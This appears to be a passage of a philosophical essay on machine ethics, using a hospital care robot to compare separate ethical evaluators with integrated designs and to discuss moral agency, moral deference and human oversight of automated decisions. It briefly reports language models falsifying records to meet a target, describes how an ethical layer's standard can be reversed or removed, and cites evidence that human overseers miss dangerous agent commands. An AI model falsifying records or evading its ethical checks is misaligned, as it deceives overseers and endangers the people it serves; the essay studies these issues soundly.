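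Simpson considers the argument unsound. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) compares the weapons with real soldiers, who are likely but not certain to act for the right reasons, and argues that a machine incapable of acting for the wrong reasons is morally preferable. On a ward, the comparison would be with a nurse who might withhold a snack out of spite. This reply supports using the robot, but it doesn't support the responsiveness claim, because it accepts that the machine acts for no reasons.

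Another reply is that useful machines would need more moral ability than the objection allows. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a military robot must make the same distinctions as a soldier, such as telling combatants from non-combatants, and that because it will sometimes make mistakes, it should also be able to interpret and respond to human blame. The point about blame is stronger, because a robot that changed its conduct after a justified complaint would be responding to at least one kind of reason. Making distinctions doesn't require this, since a thermometer can distinguish a feverish patient from a healthy one without treating the fever as a reason to do anything.

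Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems can be moral agents. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes one camp that thinks sufficiently complex systems could have the capacities for moral agency, and another that thinks current systems act merely in accordance with reasons. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several recent defences of AI minds, including Semler's argument that AI systems may have moral concepts and moral understanding and may respond to moral reasons. These defences mostly concern language models and similar systems, so they give little support to the claim that a rule engine comparing a glucose reading with a threshold has such capacities.

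The claim that the combined system responds to reasons requires a weaker condition than the one under debate. *Against Coercion* (2026) borrows the idea of *reasons-responsiveness* from Fischer and Ravizza and argues that a weak form is enough for both humans and machines. A weakly responsive agent need not always choose the best action. The paper also argues that a language model can analyse a problem deeply in text without acting on it, and infers that the ability to respond to reasons and the ability to start actions go together in humans only because of how humans evolved. If so, a combined system can coherently have an evaluator that responds to reasons and a planner that starts actions.

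Weak responsiveness is too low a standard for a care robot, though. A robot that handed over food only when a patient was about to faint would meet it, because it would respond to a reason some of the time. Fischer and Ravizza also require an intelligible pattern in the reasons that an agent recognises, including moral ones. The nine SLEEC rules produce such a pattern for the cases they cover. Low glucose changes the answer to a request for food, missing consent changes the answer to a request for data, and the changes mostly make sense to a person who knows the ward. But the rules don't represent why low glucose matters, so they cannot be used to extend the pattern to a case their writers left out.

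The third premise is therefore plausible if "acts ethically" describes only the system's behaviour and what explains it, but false if it also means that the system deserves moral credit.

### What a blocked action says about the planner

Sifakis argues that blocking a system's action does not show that the system recognises the prohibition. He makes a similar point about the trolley problem, in which someone must choose which people a runaway vehicle will hit. An observer can judge a driverless car's path by ethical principles, but cannot tell from the path whether the car recognised that it had alternatives or faced a dilemma.

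When the evaluator stops the planner from showing a patient's results to a visitor, the planner still contains nothing about privacy. This is decisive against the transfer claim but a weaker objection to the responsiveness claim, because the recognition of privacy may be in the evaluator. Anyone with access to the evaluator's rules can check whether they mention consent and whether the lack of consent led to the block.

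Sifakis also says that when an enforcement mechanism breaks down, the failure is technical and not necessarily an ethical decision. If the evaluator's connection drops and the planner discloses the results, the planner has not become unethical, because it was never ethical.

The planner could change if it learned from the evaluator. Neufeld's Pac-Man agent, trained with penalties for breaking the norms, ate far fewer ghosts than the agent trained on rewards alone, even with the supervisor switched off. The change in behaviour lasted, but the agent may have learned only that eating ghosts brings penalties. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) proposes that a system has ethics of its own only if an internally organised morality explains its moral behaviour better than externally imposed rules or training do. The paper compares rule-based moral agents to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world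 chess champion in 1997, and requires moral reasoning for a system to count as more than that. The Pac-Man agent would not pass this test. The test does not require consciousness, so a future planner might pass it without having feelings.

### The moral Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with a rule book, written in English, for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the symbols and passes back answers that a Chinese speaker would find fluent, yet he understands none of the conversation. A computer running a program does no more than he does, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

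The moral version of the Chinese room thought experiment restricts the conversation to moral questions. Suppose a message describes a diabetic patient who has low glucose and wants food. The man in the room follows a rulebook and produces symbols that mean "give them a snack". He gives good moral advice without knowing that there is a patient.

A working group at the seminar documented by Fisher and colleagues discussed whether a moral version of Searle's Chinese room argument shows that symbol-processing machines cannot be moral agents. Many members found the moral version less convincing than the original. Those with an undemanding idea of moral agency tended to think that it does not require understanding in Searle's sense. Several thought that consciousness is necessary for being owed moral consideration but not for being a moral agent.

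The best-known answer to Searle is the *systems reply*, according to which the man does not understand Chinese but the whole system of man, rule book and notes does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports Searle's response that he could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, but he still would not know the Chinese word for hamburger. Jack Copeland objects that something inside Searle might understand even though Searle does not, much as parts of the brain solve equations that let people catch a ball. Copeland also calls it a fallacy to infer that a whole does not understand because one of its parts does not understand.

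The systems reply refutes the argument that the combined system cannot have moral understanding because its planner has none, but it gives no reason to think that the combined system does have it. Some critics, including Michael Shaffer, say that the usual versions of the reply assume what they need to prove.

The analogy also changes with the evaluator. If the evaluator is a rule engine, no part of the system clearly understands ethics, as in Searle's room, whereas a nurse in that role plainly does. The nurse's understanding does not make the whole system understand ethics, just as a driver who speaks French does not make the car understand French.

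The *virtual mind reply* holds that a running program may create a mind distinct from both the man in the room and the physical system. David Cole argues for this by imagining a program that answers questions in Chinese and in Korean, with different memories and beliefs in each language. One system would then produce two minds, so neither mind could be identical to the system. On this view, the robot's decisions in the ward may involve moral understanding that does not belong to the combined system. This would be enough for the patient, but it would not support the agency claim.

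### What makes two parts one agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit address a similar problem about committees, companies and states in *Group Agency* (2011). They say an agent needs representations of its surroundings, motivations that specify how it wants them to be, and the ability to act when the two do not match. One of their examples is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. By this standard, the planner is an agent on its own, and so is the combined system. It remains unclear whether the planner and evaluator make up one agent or two.

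For List and Pettit, a group has to keep its judgements consistent if it is to count as an agent, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose a committee of three acts as the robot's evaluator, and everyone agrees that the robot should give the snack if, and only if, the patient's glucose is low and the snack is safe:

| Member | Is glucose low? | Is the snack safe? | Give the snack? |
|---|---|---|---|
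| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the conclusion. The committee could avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the conditions and letting the conclusion follow, but it would then give a snack that two of its three members oppose. List and Pettit take such cases to show that a group agent can have a view that differs from the view of most of its members.

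The planner's schedule allows no food until dinner, but the evaluator judges that the robot should provide food now. If the evaluator can only veto, the planner will keep proposing to refuse, and nothing will reconcile the two plans. The robot then looks less like one agent than two. If the verdict instead changes the schedule, so that the planner records the snack and adjusts dinner, the same information guides what the robot does next, and it seems natural to describe the robot as one agent.

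The seminar's working group, which included List, suggested a minimal test for agency. Something can be an agent only if it makes sense to explain its behaviour by intentions. A dog that follows a person with a sausage in their pocket passes, but a falling raindrop does not. The well-connected robot would pass as a whole, since "it is trying to keep the patient well" predicts both the usual refusal and the occasional snack. The group also compared agents by their reasoning, autonomy and consciousness. It rated a driverless car as possibly intermediate in reasoning, quite high in autonomy and having no consciousness. The combined system would probably get similar ratings.

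Moral agency has further requirements. List and Pettit hold that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, has the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and controls which one it takes. The planner faces the choice and shares control of the robot's body, but it cannot judge the options morally. The evaluator can judge them but cannot help the patient without the robot. Only the two together might meet all three conditions, which is the best argument for the claim that the combined system is a moral agent.

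The argument's weak point is understanding. A company's human members can ask whether one of its rules is fair, but an evaluator with nine rules can't, even when it is connected to a planner. The argument is stronger if the evaluator is a capable language model, though it then depends on disputed claims about what such models understand. *Asymmetric Communication* rejects any attempt to establish moral agency from a list of capacities, because it treats moral agency as a standing that people confer on one another when they hold each other to norms.

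### Four test cases

In a *lucky veto*, two patients have swapped watches. One of them asks for food, and the evaluator takes a low glucose reading from the wrong watch and overrules the robot's refusal. By coincidence, the patient who asked does have low glucose and needs the snack. Giving the snack is permissible and results from a moral evaluation, but the robot would have given it even if this patient's glucose had been normal. The third premise is therefore too generous, because the evaluation must also depend on the facts of the case in the right way.

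A *fixed lock* raises a different difficulty. Engineers who want to prevent overdoses fit the robot's medicine drawer with a lock that opens only at set times. The drawer is shut because of a moral evaluation, but the engineers made that evaluation long before the present patient arrived. The drawer stays shut even if that patient is in severe pain and needs a harmless painkiller. The argument therefore requires an evaluation of the present decision as well as the design.

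This amendment poses a problem for SLEEC rules, because people wrote them in advance too. Unlike the lock, which responds only to the time, the rules respond to glucose, consent, sleep and much else, and they represent their results as duties. Still, the responsiveness claim is a matter of degree, because an engineer could add conditions to the lock one at a time until it worked like the rule engine, and it is hard to say at which point it would begin to respond to moral reasons.

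With a *remote adviser*, the robot sends its difficult decisions to a doctor in another city and carries out the doctor's instructions. The doctor understands the patient's needs as well as the video link allows. Distance doesn't affect the responsiveness claim as long as the answer arrives in time and the robot follows it. But the arrangement doesn't support the agency claim, because the doctor was already a moral agent and the robot extends the doctor's reach as a telephone would. If the same doctor advised forty robots, it would be strange to conclude that this created forty new moral agents.

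Finally, a loose cable leaves the evaluator *disconnected*. It still receives the glucose reading and still correctly concludes that the patient should have a snack, but this has no effect because the conclusion never reaches the planner, which refuses. It would also be unfair to say that the robot knowingly neglected the patient, since the part that refused had no access to the part that represented the duty.

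The loose cable might go unnoticed for weeks if no patient with low glucose asked for food. During that time, the robot's visible behaviour would match that of a robot with a working evaluator. Responsiveness thus depends partly on what a system *would* do in cases that have not come up, so a record without errors cannot establish it. A tester would have to give the robot a low glucose reading and see whether its answer changed.

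Under the amended argument, a combined system acts ethically in a given situation if an evaluation of its decision, based on the relevant facts and a sound standard, controls what it does. The care robot meets this condition in many of the situations its rules cover, although it is not a moral agent in any demanding sense and its planner still contains no ethical knowledge.

### Acting on another's moral judgement

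A planner that acts on a verdict it cannot assess resembles a person who does what someone else judges right without seeing why. Philosophers call this *moral deference*, and many find it suspect. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions as reliably as a map app gives directions. Relying on the moral app seems wrong even if its answers are always correct, whereas relying on the map app seems reasonable.

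The puzzle is strongest in cases of *pure* moral deference, which *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* describes as cases where the person who defers already knows every relevant non-moral fact that the adviser knows. An evaluator that only reported low glucose to the planner would be supplying a fact, but if the planner already had the reading and the evaluator told it to give the snack, the deference would be pure.

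Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) discusses a standard example in which Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat, realises that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes her. According to Hills, Eleanor lacks moral understanding. As *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* summarises Hills's view, people who have moral understanding can explain why something is right or wrong, follow other people's explanations and work out moral conclusions. Eleanor may be right about meat without knowing what her friend's reasons imply about leather shoes.

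Hills connects this lack of understanding with moral worth, as does Sarah McGrath in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009). An action has moral worth only if the agent performs it for the reasons that make it right, and someone who knows *that* an action is right but not *why* cannot fully meet this condition. McGrath adds that choosing a moral adviser is a problem, because people can check a weather forecaster against the weather but can check a moral adviser only by using their own moral judgement.

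Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) answers that people rely on moral advice all the time and are often right to. In one of her examples, a journalist preparing for a dangerous trip cannot decide whether dodging her family's questions would amount to lying, so she asks a friend whose judgement she trusts. Such advice helps when self-interest might distort a person's judgement, or when the adviser is better at drawing a particular moral distinction, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays.

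Sliwa thinks that in the troubling cases, people blame deference for other faults. In one, a man sees a drowning child and phones a friend to ask whether saving the child is worth ruining his suit. People are disturbed that he needed to ask. She replies to McGrath that people have no independent check on their own moral judgement either. She also argues that a person who seeks reliable advice in order to do the right thing is already acting well. If the resulting action lacks full moral worth, that is because of the person's ignorance, not the advice.

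David Enoch also defends deference in *A defense of moral deference* (2014). He argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of acting wrongly, so they must sometimes defer to a moral expert. He traces the remaining unease about deference to the emotions that usually accompany moral judgement. A good person cares about the suffering animal itself and not only about avoiding whatever turns out to be wrong.

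### Deference without understanding

These arguments concern people, and the planner differs from people in ways that weaken some of the arguments and strengthen others. Howell distinguishes deferring in belief from deferring in action. Someone who wears the shirt their partner recommends, without forming a view about it, defers only in action. The planner has no moral beliefs, so it too can defer only in action, and even "defer" may be the wrong word for software that has no choice.

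Hills's criticism does not apply to the planner. She addresses adults who are able to think about moral questions and fail to do so, whereas the planner lacks that ability. Its compliance has no moral worth, but its own decisions had none either, so deferring takes no moral worth away. Howell says that young children and sociopaths should often defer. He thinks deference goes wrong in other cases because it bypasses the person's character, which the planner does not have.

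The criticism fits some language models better. The models that falsified records to meet a target could judge that conduct unethical when asked. If an evaluator overruled such a model, the model would be deferring on a question it might have worked out itself.

One of Howell's concerns applies to the planner in a practical form. He argues that a belief acquired by deference may not connect with a person's other beliefs or give them a basis for new ones. Similarly, a planner that obeys one verdict about a snack learns nothing it can use in later decisions. If a patient with low glucose asks for juice the next day and the evaluator has no rule about drinks, the earlier correction doesn't help the planner decide how to respond.

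Sliwa's arguments about bias and skill carry over easily because neither depends on the recipient understanding the advice. An evaluator without the goal of keeping to the meal schedule is less likely to overlook a hungry patient, and one with rules about glucose can make a distinction that the planner cannot. Her point that advice can teach people to make better distinctions applies only to a planner that learns.

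Sliwa's defence of moral worth does not apply to the planner, because the planner did not seek advice out of a wish to do the right thing. Sliwa also separates taking advice from letting someone else decide. She describes a woman who has lost all confidence and leaves every moral decision to her husband. Sliwa says this isn't really testimony, because the woman is no longer deciding for herself. An evaluator that can override the planner is in the husband's position. For a person, this would be a serious loss of autonomy, but the planner has no moral autonomy to lose, so neither the objection nor Sliwa's defence applies.

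Enoch's argument applies to the people who put the planner on the ward, because they have a duty to minimise their risk of wrongdoing and the planner does not. If they know that the planner cannot recognise a patient in danger, and a reliable evaluator is available, they have a strong reason to connect it and make sure the robot follows it. They then also face McGrath's problem, because they have to decide whose moral judgement the evaluator should apply. They can test the evaluator on cases where they are confident of the answer, such as a patient with low glucose who asks for food, but they have no independent way to tell whether it is right on cases that divide the staff.

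## Ethical judgement in a separate module or throughout the system

The planner defers to the evaluator because the designers put all the ethical reasoning there. They could instead have spread it throughout the robot. In *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher distinguish a *governor*, a subsystem that does the ethical reasoning and constrains the rest of the system, from a *global* ethical system, in which ethical reasoning is part of every decision.

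The two designs can differ even in how they handle decisions that look trivial, such as when the care robot should recharge. With a governor, the planner makes this decision alone unless a rule applies. *Enforcing Machine Ethics* (Slocombe and Dennis, 2021) mentions healthcare systems by Michael and Susan Anderson that treat even recharging as an ethical decision. Recharging can affect people because the robot can't fetch them food while it charges.

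In *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, 2023), Dennis treats the choice of design as partly an engineering question. Some settings call for rigorous ethical reasoning in every decision, while in others a governor with transparent rules may be enough. The need for ethical reasoning throughout the system grows as systems enter surroundings their designers understand poorly. A governor would probably be enough for a robot that carries meals along one corridor, but it might not be for one that works in a patient's home.

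### The case for a separate module

According to Slocombe and Dennis, the main reason to use a governor is that it can stay simple and predictable while the rest of the system is complex. A hospital that wants to know how the care robot treats consent can read nine rules instead of the whole planner. Formal verification is also easier, because the proof has to cover only the governor.

Separation also makes the standard easier to change. If a ward changes its visitor policy, someone can edit a rule without modifying the planner. Vivek Nallur, Dennis's co-author, warns that people can get locked into one technique for ethical reasoning because they have built so much around it. He prefers systems that can swap one technique for another.

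A separate module might also serve several systems. Alves and colleagues keep their ethical agent apart from the agent that drives a car so that it could eventually advise more than one vehicle. If a pedestrian hurries across the road while the car has a green light, the ethical agent recommends braking, because it gives 10 points to keeping road users safe and 9 to following the traffic rules. Alves and colleagues had not yet built the system, and they note that two vehicles at one junction might receive conflicting recommendations. The driving agent can also reject the advice, so the ethical agent would need more than advisory power to guarantee an outcome.

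These advantages shrink as the governor becomes more capable. Slocombe and Dennis compare a simple judge that forbids all killing with a complex one that might allow one death to prevent fifty. The complex judge needs much more information about the situation, and its rules are harder to verify. On the ward, a flat ban on sharing medical data is easy to check, but adding an exception for emergencies requires the evaluator to detect them.

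### Moral and practical costs in one number

Jahn and colleagues designed GRACE to address what they call the *flattening problem*. Most AI agents choose actions through a single policy that combines practical aims and moral constraints. Jahn and colleagues argue that this hides the grounds for decisions and makes moral behaviour fragile in new situations. It also gives the people affected no clear point at which to object, and testers have to verify the whole policy at once. GRACE instead determines what is permissible before the original agent pursues its goal.

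Suppose the care robot adds harm to the patient and energy use into one cost. A patient with low glucose asks for food while the robot is charging:

| Battery | Action | Harm to patient | Energy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Fetch the snack now | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| New | Finish charging first | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Worn | Fetch the snack now | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Worn | Finish charging first | 6 | 1 | 7 |

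The robot fetches the snack if its battery is new but finishes charging first if the battery is worn, although the patient's need is the same. Scheutz gives a similar example in which a robot either carries a severely wounded person to hospital or only calls for help, depending on how much energy carrying the person would take. He thinks the robot should help directly, however much energy that takes.

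Giving harm more weight creates a different problem. If harm counted ten times as much, the robot with the worn battery would fetch the snack, because fetching it would cost 27 and waiting would cost 61. But the robot would also run its battery down to bring a magazine to a patient who minded waiting only slightly. If that wait counts as a harm of 1 and the energy costs are the same, fetching the magazine costs 7 and waiting costs 11. Scheutz suggests that the right way to combine moral and practical costs may differ between situations.

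GRACE instead makes the moral judgement first and considers energy afterwards. With a suitable rule, its moral module would exclude the delay, and energy would matter only in choosing how to fetch the snack. This order is harder to maintain when a practical fact becomes morally relevant. If the worn battery would fail in the corridor, the patient would get nothing, so the moral module would need information about the battery too.

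The flattening argument is a good objection to a single score, but it does not by itself justify a separate module. The ethical agent of Alves and colleagues is separate, yet it measures people's safety and obedience to traffic rules on one scale. One agent can also keep two scores, as Neufeld's Pac-Man agents did when they received penalties for breaking norms. One version added a weighted norm score to the game score. Another compared actions by the norms first and used the game score only to break ties.

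In the small maze, both versions learned the same behaviour. In a larger maze with two ghosts, the agent that put the norms strictly first stayed at its starting point, where it could not break them. A care robot whose norms were all prohibitions might similarly stay on its charger all day, so it also needs duties to act, such as providing the snack.

### Scheutz's argument for deep integration

Scheutz wants designers to integrate moral competence deeply into a robot's control architecture. His argument has three main premises:

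- Any ordinary decision can become morally charged.
- Current methods of decision-making take no account of morality, so robots that use them will cause avoidable harm.
- Adding simple checks to these methods will not fix them.

He supports the last premise with a series of repairs, each of which leaves a new gap. For the care robot, they might go like this:

1. The planner refuses food outside mealtimes, so engineers forbid it to refuse when glucose is low.
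2. The robot now does nothing when a patient with low glucose asks for food, so they forbid inaction in that case too.
3. They tell the robot to take the permitted action with the highest score. It brings a magazine.
4. They forbid everything except giving an approved snack, but one day the kitchen has none left. Every option is now forbidden, so the robot falls back on its highest-scoring action, which is to refuse.

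The last repair fails because the planner's score does not reflect how serious each wrong is, so the robot needs some way to compare wrongs. The planner does not have to make that comparison itself. Ethan ranked violations by severity without changing the route planner. Scheutz's own remedy is to reason with explicit obligations, norms and values, which a separate module could also do.

His claim about ordinary decisions supports integration better. He imagines a factory delivery robot that stops suddenly to avoid an obstacle, and a worker who was about to dash past runs into it. An evaluator that judges only tasks would not consider the stop. Likewise, the care robot's evaluator could approve delivering lunch but have no influence over the sharp braking that makes a patient with a walking frame fall.

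Even so, the robot may not need to reason about ethics each time it brakes. Engineers could make it slow down gradually near patients, which would be implicit ethics in Moor's sense. Cases where gradual braking would hurt someone are harder, and a separate evaluator may be too slow to help with them.

Scheutz also acknowledges that it is unclear what human moral competence consists of. That is a reason to be cautious about deep integration, because a mistaken account of morality would be harder to remove from a whole architecture than from one module.

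### Ethics in the operating system

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, argue that ethical control is "dangerously brittle" if it sits above a robot's operating system, the basic software on which its other programs run. They propose an *ethical substrate*, a layer that separates all the robot's higher-level programs from its sensors and motors. The substrate must approve every action, and ideally every new or altered program.

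One premise is that checking programs separately can miss how they interact. In one example, a robot looks after a patient who needs money, and an empathy program obliges the robot to meet the patient's needs. The robot has no legal way to earn money, so it can fulfil this duty only by selling drugs, which its designers have forbidden. Each program passes a check on its own, but when the researchers gave a theorem prover all the facts and duties together, it found the contradiction.

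The care robot could have the same problem. Suppose one program requires it to answer visitors' questions truthfully, and another records that a patient's glucose is low. Neither program discloses anything alone, but together they breach the patient's privacy when a visitor asks why the patient looks pale.

This is a strong argument against approving programs one at a time. It is weaker against a governor that checks everything the robot is about to say, because the governor could block the disclosure no matter which programs produced it. The check has to cover the robot's combined behaviour, but it does not have to be in the operating system.

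Finding a contradiction also doesn't determine how to resolve it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest rejecting the new program or making the fewest changes that restore consistency. But the number of changes is a poor guide to which rule to delete. On the ward, deleting the privacy rule would remove the contradiction just as well as deleting the duty to answer visitors.

Their other premise is that people can easily remove high-level controls. They compare these controls to a car's speed limiter, which an owner can disable without making the car harder to drive. They also imagine terrorists who steal a military robot and discard its ethical software. The premise is true of the care robot, because its planner would still send it to deliver lunch if someone disconnected the evaluator. A layer that every action had to pass through would be harder to remove. Engineers could give an external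 evaluator similar protection by making the robot wait for the evaluator's approval, but then the robot would also stop delivering lunch if it lost the connection.

The ethical substrate is part of the operating system, but it resembles a governor more than a global design because it is a distinct layer, and the programs above it need not contain any ethics. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord mainly defend a governor that nobody can bypass. They also give a reason for keeping ethics out of those programs: the makers of the empathy program have neither the expertise nor a business reason to add general ethical reasoning.

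They had not built one in 2015 because they lacked access to the operating systems of healthcare and military robots. In the later paper with Nallur and Dennis, they still maintain that only this approach guarantees that the chosen ethical code stays in force, for example against cybercriminals. Dennis replies that even if such a system reasons correctly, the people who supply its ethical knowledge can make mistakes. If the operating system enforced a bad rule, that rule would be harder to escape.

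### Moral choices outside the evaluator

Even with a separate evaluator, the rest of the system may make moral choices. Dennis and Fisher noticed this in robots whose control software shortlisted options for an ethical layer. According to Slocombe and Dennis, the control software in Bremner's robots searched only a limited set of options for efficiency. If the governor had been unable to request more options, a decision about computing time could have determined whether the person got help.

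In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) had the ethical layer generate the options itself instead of receiving a shortlist from the controller. In their experiments, one small humanoid robot played a person choosing between two buttons, and a second robot knew which button was correct. The second robot's ethical layer considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button. Its designers made a moral contribution by including pointing, because without it the robot could at best have blocked the person's way to the wrong button. The layer also had to predict where the person was going and how they would respond to pointing, so it contained much more than a moral standard.

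The standard itself took up one line of code. By changing that line, the researchers produced three different robots:

| Robot | What it maximised | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The person's result | Pointed to the correct button if the person was heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | Its own result | Walked to the correct button, whatever the person did |
| Aggressive | The opposite of the person's result | Pointed to the wrong button if the person was heading for the correct one |

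The options and predictions were the same in all three. In this robot, the standard was separate from the abilities that served it, so anyone with access to the code could reverse the standard. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering cannot prevent such misuse, and that the remedy requires governance backed by legislation. A global design would not necessarily be safer, because it would also need to understand people well enough to help them, and someone could use that understanding to harm them.

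GRACE does not fully separate the two kinds of reasoning either, since its decision module settles any conflict that the ranking of reasons leaves open. That module is also a version of the original agent, adapted to take in the moral module's verdicts. It may estimate how likely an action is to count as one of the permitted types, and a mistake there could have moral consequences, although the guard provides a further check.

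Replacing the planner while leaving the evaluator unchanged could test the separation. If patients then received worse treatment, the old planner had probably contributed something morally important, such as a better list of options.

### Training the planner on the evaluator's verdicts

A planner that learns from the evaluator's verdicts itself learns part of the moral standard. Neufeld's agents learned from penalties based on the normative supervisor's reasoning, and in the small maze much of the effect remained when the supervisor was off.

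The larger maze had a blue ghost and an orange one, and the norms forbade Pac-Man to eat either. Neufeld trained each agent for 300 games and tested it for 1,000:

| Training | Supervisor during tests | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | No | 90.8% | 1,545.91 | 0.823 | 0.846 |
| Rewards and penalties | No | 91.9% | 1,228.40 | 0.019 | 0.015 |
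| Rewards only | Yes | 91.1% | 1,216.41 | 0.002 | 0.041 |
| Rewards and penalties | Yes | 90.4% | 1,204.47 | 0 | 0.021 |

Without the supervisor, training with penalties reduced the total number of ghosts eaten per game from about 1.67 to 0.034, slightly better than the 0.043 achieved by supervision without such training. Neufeld suggests this is probably because an agent can get trapped between two edible ghosts and have to eat one. The supervisor can't prevent this once the agent is trapped, but an agent trained with penalties learns to avoid some of these situations. Similarly, a care robot's planner might learn to deliver lunch before a patient's glucose falls, but an evaluator that only vetoed individual actions could not teach it to do so.

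The tests used the same maze as the training, so they do not show whether the behaviour would last in new surroundings, or if the agent kept learning from the game's rewards after the penalties stopped. A planner that kept learning only to meet its schedule might gradually lose what it had learned from the evaluator.

Training the standard into the agent also makes it harder to change. Neufeld next permitted Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. A supervised agent trained on rewards alone ate 0.831 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones. An unsupervised agent trained with penalties under the same norms still avoided both colours, because its inputs included the number of ghosts nearby but not their colour. Once Neufeld gave it separate inputs for the two colours, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game.

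If the ward decided to allow juice between meals, an evaluator could apply the new rule the same day. A trained planner would need retraining, which would fail if the planner's inputs did not distinguish juice from other drinks.

Penalties can also do too little to steer the planner away from conflicts between norms. If one norm overrides another, Neufeld's method treats obeying the stronger norm as full compliance. Neufeld thinks this is right for a parent who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital, but less suitable when the agent's own actions caused the conflict. Suppose the care robot delivers lunch late, the patient's glucose drops dangerously, and the robot has to disclose this to a visitor to get help. The planner would receive no penalty for the disclosure, so the disclosure would not train it to deliver lunch on time.

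Neufeld recommends keeping the supervisor after training, to correct violations the agent could have avoided and to record any that still occur. In the larger maze, the agent with both the training and the supervisor ate the fewest ghosts. But when a planner has learned from its evaluator, their agreement is poor evidence that the verdict is right, because both may follow the same mistaken rule.

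## People and language models as evaluators

None of the care robot's nine rules covers a drowsy patient whose glucose falls between meals and who does not ask for food. A nurse who looked in would probably see that something was wrong, and a language model that received the readings might too. General evaluators like these are attractive because they can judge cases that the rule writers did not foresee.

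*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes the same attraction in courts, schools and welfare offices. Fixed rules make officials consistent. Discretion lets them respond to circumstances the rules don't mention, but it also allows bias and arbitrary treatment. An evaluator free to help the drowsy patient is also free to treat the next patient differently, so its value depends on how good its judgements are.

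### How well people catch a system's mistakes

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents about human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Others let a person override the machine, and a third group requires "meaningful" oversight, in which the person understands the algorithm and also considers other information. Green concluded that most research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies call for.

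People who oversee automated systems sometimes trust them too much and sometimes override them wrongly. London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk-assessment software, typically to detain people it had recommended for release. Explaining the software's reasoning did not reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. However, staff who used a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County overrode many of its errors.

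One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less for oneself. It produces *errors of commission*, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, a nurse might accept the robot's refusal of a snack even though the screen shows a low glucose reading. It also produces *errors of omission*, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. The drowsy patient is at risk of this second error because the lack of an alert may reassure the nurse.

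*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured the first kind. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
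|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of these mammograms correctly. A hospital could avoid the problem by asking nurses to decide before they see the robot's choice. But that would double the work, and hospitals usually use robots to reduce nurses' work.

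Automation bias varies between groups. In a 2026 pilot study of mostly nurses, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they reported trusting them less than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied on AI advice very little. The dermatologists were classifying images in their own field, which may explain some of the difference.

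These experiments concern factual mistakes. People may be better at recognising a moral wrong than a misclassified mammogram, but the experiments cannot show this. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on oversight is either conceptual or relies on artificial checking tasks, so there is little direct evidence from real workplaces.

### Time and attention

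Suppose the care robot makes 1,000 decisions a day and one of them is wrong. A nurse who spent ten seconds on each would need almost three hours to check them all, and would have to stay alert through hundreds of correct decisions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) makes the general point that organisations use only AI systems that perform very well, so the remaining errors are hard for an overseer to detect.

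Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how often people refuse dangerous commands from an AI agent. Claude Code writes programs and runs commands, and by default it used to ask the user to approve many of those commands. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the agent and replaced one approval request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

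An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was using the study to justify replacing human approval with its own product. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. But low stakes do not easily explain the decline within a session, since the stakes did not change.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's requests to take individual actions, but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. This may be because plans contain more to object to, but it also suggests that a nurse might do better reviewing the robot's plan for the day than approving each action. However, the plan would not cover unexpected changes, such as a patient becoming drowsy that afternoon.

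### How well language models reason about moral cases

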